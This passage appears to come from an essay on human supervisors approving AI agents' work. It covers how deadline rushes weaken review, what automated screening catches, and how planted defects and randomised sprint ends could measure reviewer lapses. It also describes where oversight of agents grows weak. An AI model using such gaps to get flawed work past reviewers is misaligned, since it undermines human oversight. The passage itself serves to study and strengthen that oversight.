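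Automated screening reduces the workload rather than changing its timing. If software could safely clear 400 of the 500 outputs, the procrastinating supervisor would have only 28 left for her last day and could give each one the full 9.6 minutes. She would miss 20% of the defects in the outputs she reviewed, with or without a deadline. The total number of missed defects would also depend on how many were in the 400 outputs she never saw. Anthropic's check missed 11% of the dangerous commands in its own test, and the company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

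### What a company could measure

Most software companies already record the dates they need to look for a rush. They could count approvals by day of the sprint and calculate the excess mass on the last day. They would also need to count when outputs arrived, because if agents deliver most of their work on the last day, approvals will cluster there even when every supervisor responds promptly. *Agile Metrics for a University Software Engineering Course* (2018) proposed a simple version for student teams, which counts changes saved in the last minutes before a sprint deadline.

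A company can't tell from dates alone whether the late approvals are worse. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, and the quality of a sample of their reviews. It also recommends testing reviewers with planted proposals that are materially wrong, which the software blocks before they can do harm.

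Planted defects could show whether a supervisor misses more near a deadline because she is rushing or because she left the hard cases to last. The software would pick outputs at random and insert a defect in each as she opens it, much as Anthropic swapped a prompt partway through a session. The order in which she reviews outputs then wouldn't affect which day the planted defects fall on. She might still find them harder to spot in complicated outputs, so the company should compare outputs of similar length and difficulty.

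Planting about 30 defects on the last day and 30 on other days would give the company an 80% chance of detecting the gap in the main example, where the supervisor misses 57% of defects on the last day and 23% on other days. Ten supervisors would be enough to run this test in one sprint if each received three planted defects on the last day and three earlier. With the mild present bias, she misses 34% on the last day and 21% on other days, and the company would need about 190 planted defects in each group for the same chance of detecting the difference.

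A company that still has people writing code could run the same test on their pull requests, with the same reviewers on the same days. If reviewers miss more defects on the last day in both human and agent work, the deadline is the likely cause and the agents mainly add volume. If the last-day rise appears only in agents' work, the habit of trusting agents probably matters too. The company could also assign sprint ends to teams at random, so that on any given date, supervisors at their deadline and supervisors in mid-sprint are reviewing output from the same version of the same agent.
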